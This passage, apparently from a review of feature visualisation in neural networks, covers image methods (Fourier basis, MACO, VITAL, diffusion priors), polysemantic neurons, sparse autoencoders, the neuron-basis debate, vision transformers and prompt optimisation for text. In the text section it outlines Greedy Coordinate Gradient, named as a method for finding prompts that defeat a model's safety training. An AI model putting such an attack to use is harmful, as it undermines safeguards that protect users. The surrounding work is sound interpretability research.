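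The Fourier transform leaves one correlation in place, between the red, green and blue values of a photograph, which tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured this correlation in the training images and used the Cholesky decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, to replace the three colours with uncorrelated mixtures of them. The resulting images looked much better and formed sooner, although differences in settings make a fair comparison difficult.

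It is unclear whether preconditioning also acts as a regulariser. Suppose that the unit's response has a single peak, where a visible pattern and an invisible one both have a strength of 1, and that each step closes 1% of the remaining distance. Without preconditioning, both patterns reach a strength of about 0.63 after 100 steps. If preconditioning slows the invisible pattern by a factor of 100, that pattern reaches only 0.01 in the same number of steps, and the picture looks clean. After 100,000 steps both patterns are close to 1, so preconditioning has only delayed the noise. If the response has many peaks, however, preconditioning may change the early steps enough to lead the search to a different peak, and the difference is then permanent.

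The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities because the ordinary search never finished. Preconditioning still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns with all other regularisers switched off, but the single-peak example would show the same reduction at any point before the search ended.

### The 2017 recipe

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 steps in the colour-decorrelated Fourier basis. The optimiser is Adam, which adapts the step size for each coordinate, with a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program transforms the image in this order:

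1. Pad it by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees chosen at random from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The recipe uses no generator, and it uses photographs only for the statistics that define the basis. Olah and colleagues developed it on GoogLeNet, and it works less well on newer networks.

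### MACO

Fel, Boissin and colleagues examined why in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). They used the Fourier method on a vision transformer to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then measured the average strength of every frequency. High frequencies were much stronger than in ImageNet photographs. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as LeNet and VGG. They suspect that boosting the low frequencies is not enough in very deep networks, where the high ones eventually appear no matter which transformations the program applies.

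Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of every frequency. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO leaves these free and takes the magnitudes from real images:

1. Average the magnitude of each frequency over a set of natural images, such as ImageNet. This gives a fixed list r.
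2. Combine r with a list of adjustable phases φ, and compute the image with the inverse Fourier transform: x = F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}).
3. Add random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, then cut out a random part, on average about a quarter of the image, and enlarge it.
4. Compute the unit's response to this crop and the gradient of the response with respect to the phases.
5. Change the phases, leave the magnitudes alone, and repeat from step 2. Fel and colleagues used 256 steps.
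6. Average the pixel gradients from all the steps into a transparency map, and use it to fade out the areas that the search hardly worked on.

MACO has no λ to tune, and its search adjusts half as many numbers. It also needs only two kinds of random transformation, while the Fourier method in the comparison used ten.

In tests on 500 class visualisations per network, MACO images were closer to real photographs of the class than Fourier images were, and other classifiers recognised them more often. For images made with a ResNetV2, six other networks gave the intended label to 82–97% of the MACO images and 20–64% of the Fourier images. The MACO images therefore depend less on the peculiarities of one network.

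The constraint also has a drawback, which Fel and colleagues measured on the vision transformer FlexiViT by removing parts of the method one after another. The last column gives the FID, a measure of how much a set of images differs from real ones in the features another network computes. Lower values mean more realistic images.

| Method | Logit of the class | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 211.0 |
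| MACO without transparency map | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| Also without crops | 8.18 | 299.2 |
| Also without noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| Fourier method | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 |

Removing crops and noise more than doubles the logit but makes the images less realistic, so the images that excite the unit most are not the most realistic ones. The full version of MACO still does better than the full Fourier method on both measures.

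An image with the Fourier magnitudes of a natural image can still look unnatural, because the magnitudes determine how much fine detail it contains but not how that detail is arranged. Random phases with the same magnitudes produce something like a cloudy texture, and an image with forty eyes can have much the same magnitudes as one with two. The fine detail in a photograph is also usually stronger than an adversarial perturbation, so a search over phases could in principle arrange that detail into such a perturbation.

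### Generators and denoisers

Researchers can train a model on real images and search only among the images it produces, instead of fixing a few statistics. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues did this in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), using a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from their codes, which are the responses of a late layer of CaffeNet. Its training rewarded pictures that matched the original photograph's pixels and its features in a comparison network, and that another network could not distinguish from real photographs.

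To visualise a unit, the program looks for the code y that maximises

f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where G is the generator. The gradient passes from the unit back through the image and the generator to the code, while both networks stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.005 and kept each number in the code within the range typical of real images. Changing one number can alter an object's shape, colour and position together, so the results tend to show whole objects instead of scattered parts. Generators built on earlier layers of CaffeNet gave repeated fragments again, perhaps because each number in their codes controls only a small part of the picture.

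The images were the most realistic of their time, but the generator worked best for CaffeNet, less well for GoogLeNet and worst for ResNet-50. The images for a given unit also resembled one another. To get more variety, the group later added a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from codes. Its correction to a code points roughly towards more realistic codes. Each step then moves the code to raise the probability of the class, moves it in the direction of the denoiser's correction, and adds a little random noise.

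Newer methods use diffusion models as the prior. *Diffexplainer* (2024) optimises the numerical representation of a text prompt so that a text-to-image model produces pictures that strongly activate the unit. It needs no explicit regulariser because the image model already tends to produce realistic pictures. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimises actual words, which a language model fills into blanks in a sentence, so people can read the prompt as well as look at the picture. Both methods can produce only what a prompt can describe, which is a serious limitation for units that respond to a texture or shape with no name.

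Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, also object to searching for a single best image. In many dimensions, the most probable point can be quite unlike a typical one. Take a Gaussian distribution over 10,000 numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every number is 0 at its most probable point, but random samples lie about 100 away from that point. Under the Gaussian prior above, the most probable image is the average photograph, a blur that doesn't look like any real photograph. Searching for the most probable image can therefore produce an untypical one even if the prior is accurate.

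They propose drawing samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βf(x))

where p is the distribution of natural images and β sets the weight given to the unit. Of all distributions with the same average response, this one differs least from p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. To approximate it, they start a diffusion model from noise. At each step the model predicts the finished picture, and the program adds a small change that would raise the unit's response to that prediction. They tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. The pictures scored higher than those from MACO on an automatic measure of image quality (0.58 against 0.42), and the average response was about the same (16.2 against 16.5). The method is slower and needs more memory than an ordinary search.

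### VITAL

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, address two remaining problems. On modern networks, both MACO and the Fourier method tend to fill the image with copies of the same pattern, and they often add features that have little to do with the unit. VITAL has no generator. It adjusts an image until the network's layers respond to it much as they respond to real photographs:

1. Choose reference images. For a class, these are 50 random training photographs of that class. For a neuron inside the network, they are the 50 image patches that excite it most, each from a different photograph.
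2. Run them through the network and record the responses of the channels in several layers.
3. For each channel, sort its values at all positions by size. Average the sorted lists over the reference images to get a target list.
4. Do the same for the image under optimisation, and compare each value with the one of the same rank in the target list.
5. Change the pixels to reduce the squared differences, summed over channels and layers, plus small penalties on total variation and the norm. Shift the image randomly at each step, and repeat.

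Sorting discards the positions of the responses, so an eye may appear anywhere, but it preserves the number of strong responses. Suppose a channel detects eyes and has four positions. The target list is 8, 1, 0, 0, and an image with four eyes gives 8, 8, 8, 8. Ordinary gradient ascent on this channel would favour the image with four eyes, because its responses sum to 32 instead of 9. In VITAL, the average squared difference between the two lists is (0 + 49 + 64 + 64)/4, or about 44, so the search removes the extra eyes.

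Matching alone would also copy irrelevant features. Photographs that excite a neuron for birds' beaks may often contain grass, and the target would then include the channels for grass. For neurons inside the network, Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, therefore multiplies each response by its relevance to the neuron before sorting. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the neuron's response among the units that contributed to it, layer by layer, back towards the input. Grass that does not contribute to the neuron's response gets little weight.

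The next table gives the results for class visualisations of a ResNet50. CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text descriptions. DeepInversion is an older method for generating class images that also uses statistics of the network's features.

| Images | ResNet50 gives the intended class | CLIP gives the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
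| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not applicable | 69.1% |

The CLIP column is the better test because none of the methods used CLIP to make its images. But Görgün and colleagues ran the Fourier method with MACO's noise and crops instead of the 2017 transformations, so the first row does not test the original method. For 90 neurons inside the network, MACO's images excited the neuron less on average than the 50 photographs that excite it most, while VITAL's images excited it slightly more. User studies also favoured VITAL, but it still has trouble with complex scenes such as an ambulance, and on one vision transformer it failed to show a scorpion or a water snake clearly.

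When VITAL visualises a class, its main objective does not include the class logit. The reference photographs determine which class the image shows, and the network provides the features in which the image must match them. VITAL is therefore closer to natural exemplars than one might expect of a method without a generator. When Görgün and colleagues added photographs of other classes to the references, the share of images that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6% to 61.0% with five such photographs and to 47.3% with twenty. References chosen without regard to the class or unit produced incoherent images.

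### What the prior contributes

A stronger prior makes it harder to tell which parts of a picture come from the network. Olah and colleagues raise this concern about learned priors, and Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate a generator's contribution from the network's. Ilyas and colleagues' objection about imperceptible features also applies to much weaker constraints.

The linear example from the previous section illustrates the objection. Its unit responds to the visible pattern v and to 10,000 invisible patterns u, while a second unit's score is v alone. The prior is a Gaussian that matches the images, with a standard deviation of 1 for the visible pattern and 0.1 for each invisible one. Under this prior, the best image for the first unit has v = 1 and each u = 0.0005, and the best image for the second has v = 1 and each u = 0. The invisible patterns in the first image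 have a combined length of only 0.05, so the two images look the same, and a viewer could not use them to distinguish the units even though the prior is perfectly accurate. But on ordinary images, the invisible patterns account for a fifth of the variance in the first unit's response.

A prior can also determine much of what an image shows. Zhou and colleagues used their diffusion method to make four images for one DINOv3 feature, while also optimising them to match a fixed text prompt at different strengths. The feature's response stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the images showed quite different things. Very different images can excite a unit about equally, so the prior affects which of them the method produces. This example covers only one feature, and a text prompt is a more specific influence than a general preference for natural images.

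Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their generator biased the visualisations. They trained three networks on 2,000 classes each. Half were ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half contained altered copies of the same photographs. They shuffled the quarters of each photograph for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. Although the generator had learned from normal photographs, the visualisations of the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and blurred details. The ordinary classes in the same networks often gave coherent, sharp objects with realistic colours.

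Nguyen and colleagues also examined classes such as "school bus", whose visualisations did not show the whole object. Only 2% of the training photographs for that class showed a bus in a standard view, compared with 31% for "table lamp". When they put the standard views into a separate class and retrained the network, the visualisation of the new class showed an entire bus with wheels and windows. The generator could therefore produce a whole bus, and the earlier partial views reflected the training photographs.

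These experiments are good evidence that layout, colour and sharpness can come from the network even under a strong prior. They do not answer the objection about imperceptible features, because people can see all the alterations. Nguyen and colleagues chose the penalty weight, step size and number of steps that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image excited a neuron and how recognisable it was. The quality of an image therefore does not show how well it represents the neuron.

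VITAL has an example of readability conflicting with faithfulness. Its ordinary image for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, shows the whole mushroom. When Görgün and colleagues weighted the features by relevance, mainly the cap remained. They conclude that the network relies on the cap, and that the whole mushroom is easier for people to understand but less faithful to how the network classifies. They recommend relevance weighting for neurons inside the network but leave it out of their main method for classes.

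The usual reply is that an unconstrained image can mislead too, because the search leaves the range of inputs on which the network was trained. In the linear example, the constrained search hides the invisible patterns, but the plain search greatly exaggerates them. They account for 20% of the variance in the unit's response to ordinary images, but 96% of the rise in its response during a plain search. The resulting static would lead a viewer to conclude that the unit hardly responds to the visible pattern, when that pattern accounts for most of its behaviour.

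The reply justifies using some constraint to study how a unit responds to photographs, but it doesn't justify any particular constraint. Someone who wants to know what an attacker could do to the network needs the unconstrained result. Even in ordinary use, a constraint can exclude relevant evidence. Fel and colleagues point out that a visualisation may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural-looking evidence that the model uses. Adversarial training instead builds the constraint into the network, so the search needs no separate prior.

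## What can be visualised: neurons, directions, transformers and text

A readable image can still mislead if the unit responds to several kinds of input, because a single search shows only one kind and doesn't reveal that there are others. The dog-fur unit described earlier is a mild example.

### Several images for one unit

In some early attempts to show more facets, researchers grouped photographs by the network's responses and optimised one image per group, or started the search from a varied set of photographs, which had limited success. *Feature Visualization* describes a simpler method that optimises several images together and rewards differences between them.

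To compare the images, the program computes a Gram matrix G for each one. It records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions:

Gᵢⱼ = sum over all positions of (response of channel i × response of channel j)

The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity between these matrices, each written out as a list of numbers and summed over all pairs of images a and b:

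C = − Σₐ Σ₍b≠a₎ (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖)

The search maximises C together with the unit's response. Suppose a layer has one channel for fur and one for eyes, and an image has two positions. The fur channel gives 2 at both positions and the eye channel gives 2 at one of them, so the entries of G are 8, 4, 4 and 4. Moving the eye to the other position leaves G unchanged, so the similarity between the two images is 1. Removing the eye changes the entries to 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the similarity falls to about 0.76. C therefore rewards changing what the image contains but not rearranging it.

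With this term, optimising for unit 9 in layer mixed5a produces images of several types of ball. However, the term can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, and it does not separate facets cleanly, so one image may blend a football with a golf ball. Because it rewards differences whether or not the unit has several facets, the number of distinct images does not show how many things the unit detects.

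### Polysemantic units and directions

Unit 55 in the layer mixed4e is harder to explain because its diverse images show cats and foxes, but also cars. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

The alternative is to visualise a combination of neurons. A layer with p neurons turns an image x into p numbers, a₁(x) to aₚ(x), which are the coordinates of a point in activation space. A direction v in that space assigns a weight to each neuron, and the response to be maximised is

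f(x) = v₁a₁(x) + v₂a₂(x) + … + vₚaₚ(x)

When f is a weighted sum of neurons' activations, its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients, and back-propagation still computes it in one pass. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Olah and colleagues maximised the sum of a neuron that responds to black-and-white images and one that responds to mosaics, and got a black-and-white mosaic.

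Choosing which directions to visualise is harder. Szegedy and colleagues found random directions as meaningful as single neurons, but later work by Bau, Zhou and others found that neurons were interpretable more often. In Olah and colleagues' experience, random directions often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do. They hand-picked the random directions they displayed, so those pictures are weak evidence of what a typical direction looks like.

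### Superposition

Superposition would explain why neurons are polysemantic and suggest which directions to look for. Suppose a layer with four neurons, A, B, C and D, has to represent six features. Four neurons form six pairs, so each feature can have its own pair. For example, cats could get A and B, and cars could get A and C. Neuron A then belongs to three features, and an image that maximises it may show all three.

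Suppose each feature, when present, produces activity of length 1, split equally between its two neurons. The direction for cats responds at 1 to a cat and at 0.5 to a car, because the two pairs share neuron A. If only one feature is present, a threshold between 0.5 and 1 separates cats from cars. But if a cat and a car appear together, each adds 0.5 to the response of the direction for B and C. That response reaches 1 even though the direction's own feature is absent, so the arrangement works only if few features occur at once.

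Gradient ascent can easily produce combinations that photographs rarely contain. The direction for cats overlaps with four of the other five features, so gradient ascent can keep raising the response by adding cars. Even if the direction is exactly right, the image may contain things that the direction does not represent.

### Ascent on a sparse-autoencoder feature

A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions without being told what they mean. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give the usual form. If e is the layer's activity, an encoder computes a longer list of feature strengths z, and a decoder tries to rebuild e from it:

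z = σ(W₁(e − b) + c)

ê = W₂z + b

Here b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the difference between e and ê while keeping most entries of z at or near zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature.

To visualise feature k, the program attaches the encoder to the network, freezes both and follows the gradient of zₖ with respect to the pixels. If σ sets zₖ to zero for the starting noise, the gradient is also zero and the search cannot begin. Maximising the value before σ avoids this.

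*SALVE* does this for a ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. Its autoencoder is linear, so the gradient does not vanish in this way. For each class, the paper ranks features by the size of their average value over the class's images. It then maximises the top-ranked feature for golf balls. Round shapes emerge from the noise first, then objects with a golf ball's dimpled surface.

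The paper also tests the features by changing the network's final weights. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. This is good evidence that the network uses the feature, but visualising a feature so closely tied to one class may show little more than visualising the class itself. A feature for towers is more interesting because both churches and petrol pumps activate it. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but not churches, which have other distinctive parts such as stained glass. The paper illustrates this feature with photographs rather than an optimised image.

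It is still unclear how much better these features are than neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people judged sparse-autoencoder features more interpretable than raw neurons in three vision transformers. Chiaburu and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of a feature from captioned image patches, then measured how well a model could predict the feature's activity from that explanation. This score did not correlate with the usual quality measures for vision autoencoders, which also did not correlate with one another.

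### The dispute over neurons

Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Much of the field followed, but in October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, and Chris Olah had earlier introduced the idea of superposition through a circuit they found in Inception V1.

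In the essay, Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in the late layers of Inception V1 to ordinary faults in its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. This matters for feature visualisation because many of its published examples come from Inception V1.

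The best-known polysemantic neuron in that network responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which matches unit 55. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. If so, a plain V should excite it without an animal or car in the image. The diverse images would then have correctly shown what excites the neuron but led people to the wrong conclusion about why.

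For language models, the essay estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent oddities come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

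Cammarata acknowledges that such percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak a response must be to be ignored. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, consider both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once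 about 1% of the time or less.

Because of the words "at once", a neuron could serve unrelated purposes on different occasions and still pass this test. The John neuron also shows a limit of feature visualisation, which reveals only what excites a unit. Even a perfect set of optimised inputs would make this neuron look like a mixture of computer security and scripture, because what the two topics have in common is in the output.

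Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Text written from the descriptions could also excite the neurons more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This achieves the aim of activation maximisation without a gradient, starting from an explanation instead of ending with one. Tigges and colleagues still consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

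The finding about weak activations may not mean that large models are simple. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is readable, a person may have to read more of them in a larger model.

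Other results suggest that neurons can at least compete with learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that steering a model's behaviour with neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods, but that using neurons to detect harmful text usually works less well than using classifiers trained on labelled examples. Nearly all of this evidence concerns language models. For images, the evidence for neurons comes mostly from Cammarata's retrained networks, and the evidence for autoencoder features comes mostly from comparisons whose measures disagree.

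### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers. In ViT-B16, a common version, the patches are 16 × 16 pixels and the lists have 768 entries. Each of its 12 blocks first uses attention to pass information between patches. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for every patch. The match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much of the second patch's value the first receives. A feed-forward layer then processes each patch separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function called GELU to each, and reduces them to 768 again.

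Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found that whether visualisation works depends largely on the choice of layer. Visualising queries, keys and values produced high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and late layers. Visualising the 3,072 numbers after GELU produced readable images, which progressed from edges and textures in early layers to whole objects in late ones, as in convolutional networks. They applied the method to 38 models.

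Their unit is one entry of the list, summed over all patches, and the search starts from random noise. They penalise total variation, although their formula as printed adds it to the quantity being maximised, which would reward static unless the term's weight is negative. They also average the response over several copies of the image, each made by shifting the image, rescaling and shifting its colours, and adding noise to every pixel. The added noise is not a complete remedy, because it helps only where the network's response is curved. In the linear example from earlier, the gradient is the same at every image, so averaging over noisy copies would not change it.

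One example is a unit in layer 5 whose optimised image looks like gravel. The photograph that activates it most shows a lizard on a pebbly road, and the unit responds to the gravel but not to the lizard. This check is useful because the optimised image and the response map are independent evidence of what the unit detects.

In the last layer, units respond fairly evenly across the whole image, so a response map no longer shows which part of the photograph activated the unit. Every patch carries roughly the same information by this layer. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied ViT-B16's final classifier to single patches instead of the separate summary token it normally reads, it was still right 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% for the intact network.

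Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the failure for queries, keys and values to crowding, since 768 entries have to hold many concepts. Another difference between the layers would predict the same result even without crowding. Attention uses queries and keys only through their dot products, which stay the same if both are rotated in the same way. Two networks could therefore compute the same function with different numbers in each entry, so there is no reason to expect a single entry to represent a concept. GELU rules out such rotations because it acts on each of the 3,072 entries separately. If this is the cause, the remedy would be to look for better directions in the smaller layers rather than avoid those layers.

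Transformers trained on images with captions can have units for abstract ideas, which a single optimised picture cannot convey well. In CLIP, Ghiasi and colleagues found several such units, including one for death and one for music that responds to a wide range of scenes. They show each optimised picture beside the photographs that excite the unit most.

The patches can also create a grid pattern in the gradient. A transformer's first layer applies a filter as wide as its stride, like the 2 × 2 filter in the earlier example. For a unit in that layer, the gradient of the summed response is one 16 × 16 tile repeated across the image. For deeper units the tiles vary, but nothing in the architecture makes neighbouring tiles match at their edges. Random shifts move the image relative to this grid and should make the tile edges less visible.

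### Text

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Plain gradient ascent can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but it can't change a token slightly, because there is no token a small step from "dog" towards "cat".

One way around this is to relax the problem by freely adjusting each token's embedding, the list of numbers the model converts it to. The result usually matches no real token, and replacing it with the nearest one can destroy the response. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, recount that another relaxation, which optimises probabilities over tokens, had failed on the language model BERT but had moderate success on smaller models.

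The alternative is to keep real tokens and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. Each token corresponds to a list with one entry per word in the vocabulary, all zero except for a single 1. The response has a gradient g with respect to that list. To a linear approximation, replacing token s with token t changes the response by g(t) − g(s), so one backward pass gives an estimate for every possible replacement. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding prompts that defeat a model's safety training, uses these estimates as follows:

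1. Compute the gradient at every position of the prompt.
2. For each position, list the tokens with the best estimates, for example the top 512.
3. Make several copies of the prompt, each with one token replaced by one from these lists.
4. Run the model on all the copies, keep the best one and repeat.

Thompson and colleagues adapted this method for fluent dreaming, their name for feature visualisation with readable text. Their objective for a prompt t of n tokens is

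f(t) − λR(t), where R(t) = −(1/n) Σ log p(next token | tokens before it)

Here p is a language model's probability for each token, so R is the average surprise of the text. The objective has the same form as the penalised objective for images, but the network under study can itself estimate how likely the text is.

No single λ suits every unit, so the paper's algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps eight prompts at once, each with its own λ, from 0.1 to 10. In each of 300 rounds, it makes 32 altered copies of every prompt and, for each λ, selects the one that scores best from the whole pool. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one prompt to escape local maxima.

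EPO found 12-token prompts that make Pythia-12B predict "dog" without containing the word. A fairly fluent result ends "can quickly rile your". The prompt with the strongest effect begins "canine reading Bh triv" and continues with stray punctuation.

Across 60 runs of EPO on a neuron in layer 10, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so any single run is unreliable. Above an activation of 5, the neuron responds almost only to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", including misspellings such as "exmaple". Below 5, many unrelated prompts excite it, so the strongest examples don't show its polysemanticity. Some prompts combine several cues, as in "example f.ie.", much as an optimised image may repeat an eye. A neuron in layer 3 was hard to interpret even at its highest activations, where the prompts mixed list numbers, words for components and the word "depending".

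When Thompson and colleagues used EPO to maximise activation along random directions in activation space, it found stronger responses than a scan of 100 million tokens of real text. When they restricted EPO to prompts about as predictable as ordinary text, the scan found slightly stronger responses. For these directions, the advantage of optimisation came from text that people would be unlikely to write.

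Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, applied the approach to 486 sparse-autoencoder features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They found that GCG's gradient estimates were noisy. Among the token replacements that raised the response, good estimates were hardly more common than poor ones, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the best estimates. A search over pixels can take a smaller step when the linear approximation fails, but a search over text cannot, because it has to replace whole tokens.

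ADAPT relies less on the gradient. It builds its first prompts by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability, keeping those that activate the feature. It then alternates at random between GCG's replacements and tokens sampled from the model's predictions. It develops three groups of prompts separately, so that one early success does not dominate the search, and increases a penalty on unlikely text during the run.

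| Earlier method | How it searches | Features on which ADAPT got a higher activation |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Replaces tokens, guided by the gradient | 70.4% |
| BEAST | Adds likely tokens at the end, without a gradient | 84.0% |
| EPO | Replaces, inserts and deletes tokens, with a range of fluency penalties | 78.6% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to EPO, because it measures only activation and EPO also optimises for fluency. GCG used its six prompts as six separate attempts.

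### Unreadable prompts and noisy images

Without a fluency penalty, GCG's prompts are usually gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words. They resemble the static from an unconstrained image search but are more informative. Three raters, one of them an author of *ADAPT*, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches real examples). GCG prompts with higher activations tended to score higher (correlation 0.645). Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not noticeably improve the scores, and stronger penalties lowered the activations. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than those of either version of GCG.

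Before giving a score, the raters saw an explanation of each feature and the text that activates it most strongly. They could therefore recognise a pattern in a jumble of tokens even if they could not have worked it out from the tokens alone. Cardoso and colleagues also used autoencoder features, which training pushes towards a single meaning, so the correlation might be weaker for neurons.

The size of the smallest possible change may explain part of the difference. A ten-token prompt has only ten places to change, and a reader can see every replacement, so the prompt has no direct counterpart to the many invisible contributions in the linear example. The prompt is unreadable mostly because its visible pieces are combined oddly, and some of those pieces are words the feature detects.

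Pythia-12B and Gemma 2 2B had no adversarial training in these experiments, so neither study tests whether such training would make optimised prompts more readable. A test would need a different definition of a small perturbation from the one used for images, because changing every pixel by 0.01 leaves the content of a photograph intact, but replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Training could instead perturb the embeddings by a small distance, although most perturbed embeddings would not correspond to any token.

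## What robust networks show without added constraints

For images, adversarial training changes the network's weights but not the plain search, which still has no regulariser. The claim is that, under this search, robust networks produce images that people can recognise and standard networks of the same design do not. This claim concerns only the weakest of the three meanings of "more interpretable".

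### Gradients and large perturbations

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and displayed it as a picture, using digit images, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. They cut off extreme values and rescaled the rest, but did no smoothing. The gradient followed the edges of the object in the image for robust networks, but looked like noise for standard ones.

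They then started from a test image and followed the gradient a long way, raising the loss for the correct label without choosing a new class to aim at. On Restricted ImageNet, the network had trained against L2 perturbations of length 1, and the search could now go as far as 40, which changes a typical pixel value by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding lengths were 0.314 and 4.7. With a standard network, the search only made the photograph noisier, while with a robust network it produced an image that people could take for a member of another class. Blending the original and final images in different proportions gave a fairly smooth series of pictures between the two classes.

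These distances are far larger than any used in training. Nobody could train a network to resist perturbations of length 40, because a change that large can turn a picture of one animal into a picture of another. Training on tiny perturbations had therefore altered the gradient over a much wider region. Some defences seem to work only because they leave an attacker with a useless gradient, but here the gradient is useful enough to produce a convincing picture of another class.

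Tsipras and colleagues described their experiments on gradients as "only exploratory". They showed sample pictures and did not measure how many of them people could recognise.

### Visualising single neurons

Engstrom and colleagues made the comparison for single neurons in 2019. They trained one ResNet-50 normally and another adversarially on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs of animals into nine classes (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect). The adversarial training used an L2 ball of radius ε = 3 and took seven gradient steps of size 0.5 to find an adversarial perturbation of each image. A perturbation of length 3 changes a typical pixel value by less than 0.01. They repeated the experiment on the full ImageNet and report nearly identical results.

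The units were neurons in the second-to-last layer, and the network computes class scores as weighted sums of their responses. The search used plain gradient ascent, starting from a random photograph or from noise and taking 200 steps of size 1. The image had to stay within a distance of 1,000 from its starting point, but this limit had no effect because an all-black and an all-white image of this size are only about 388 apart.

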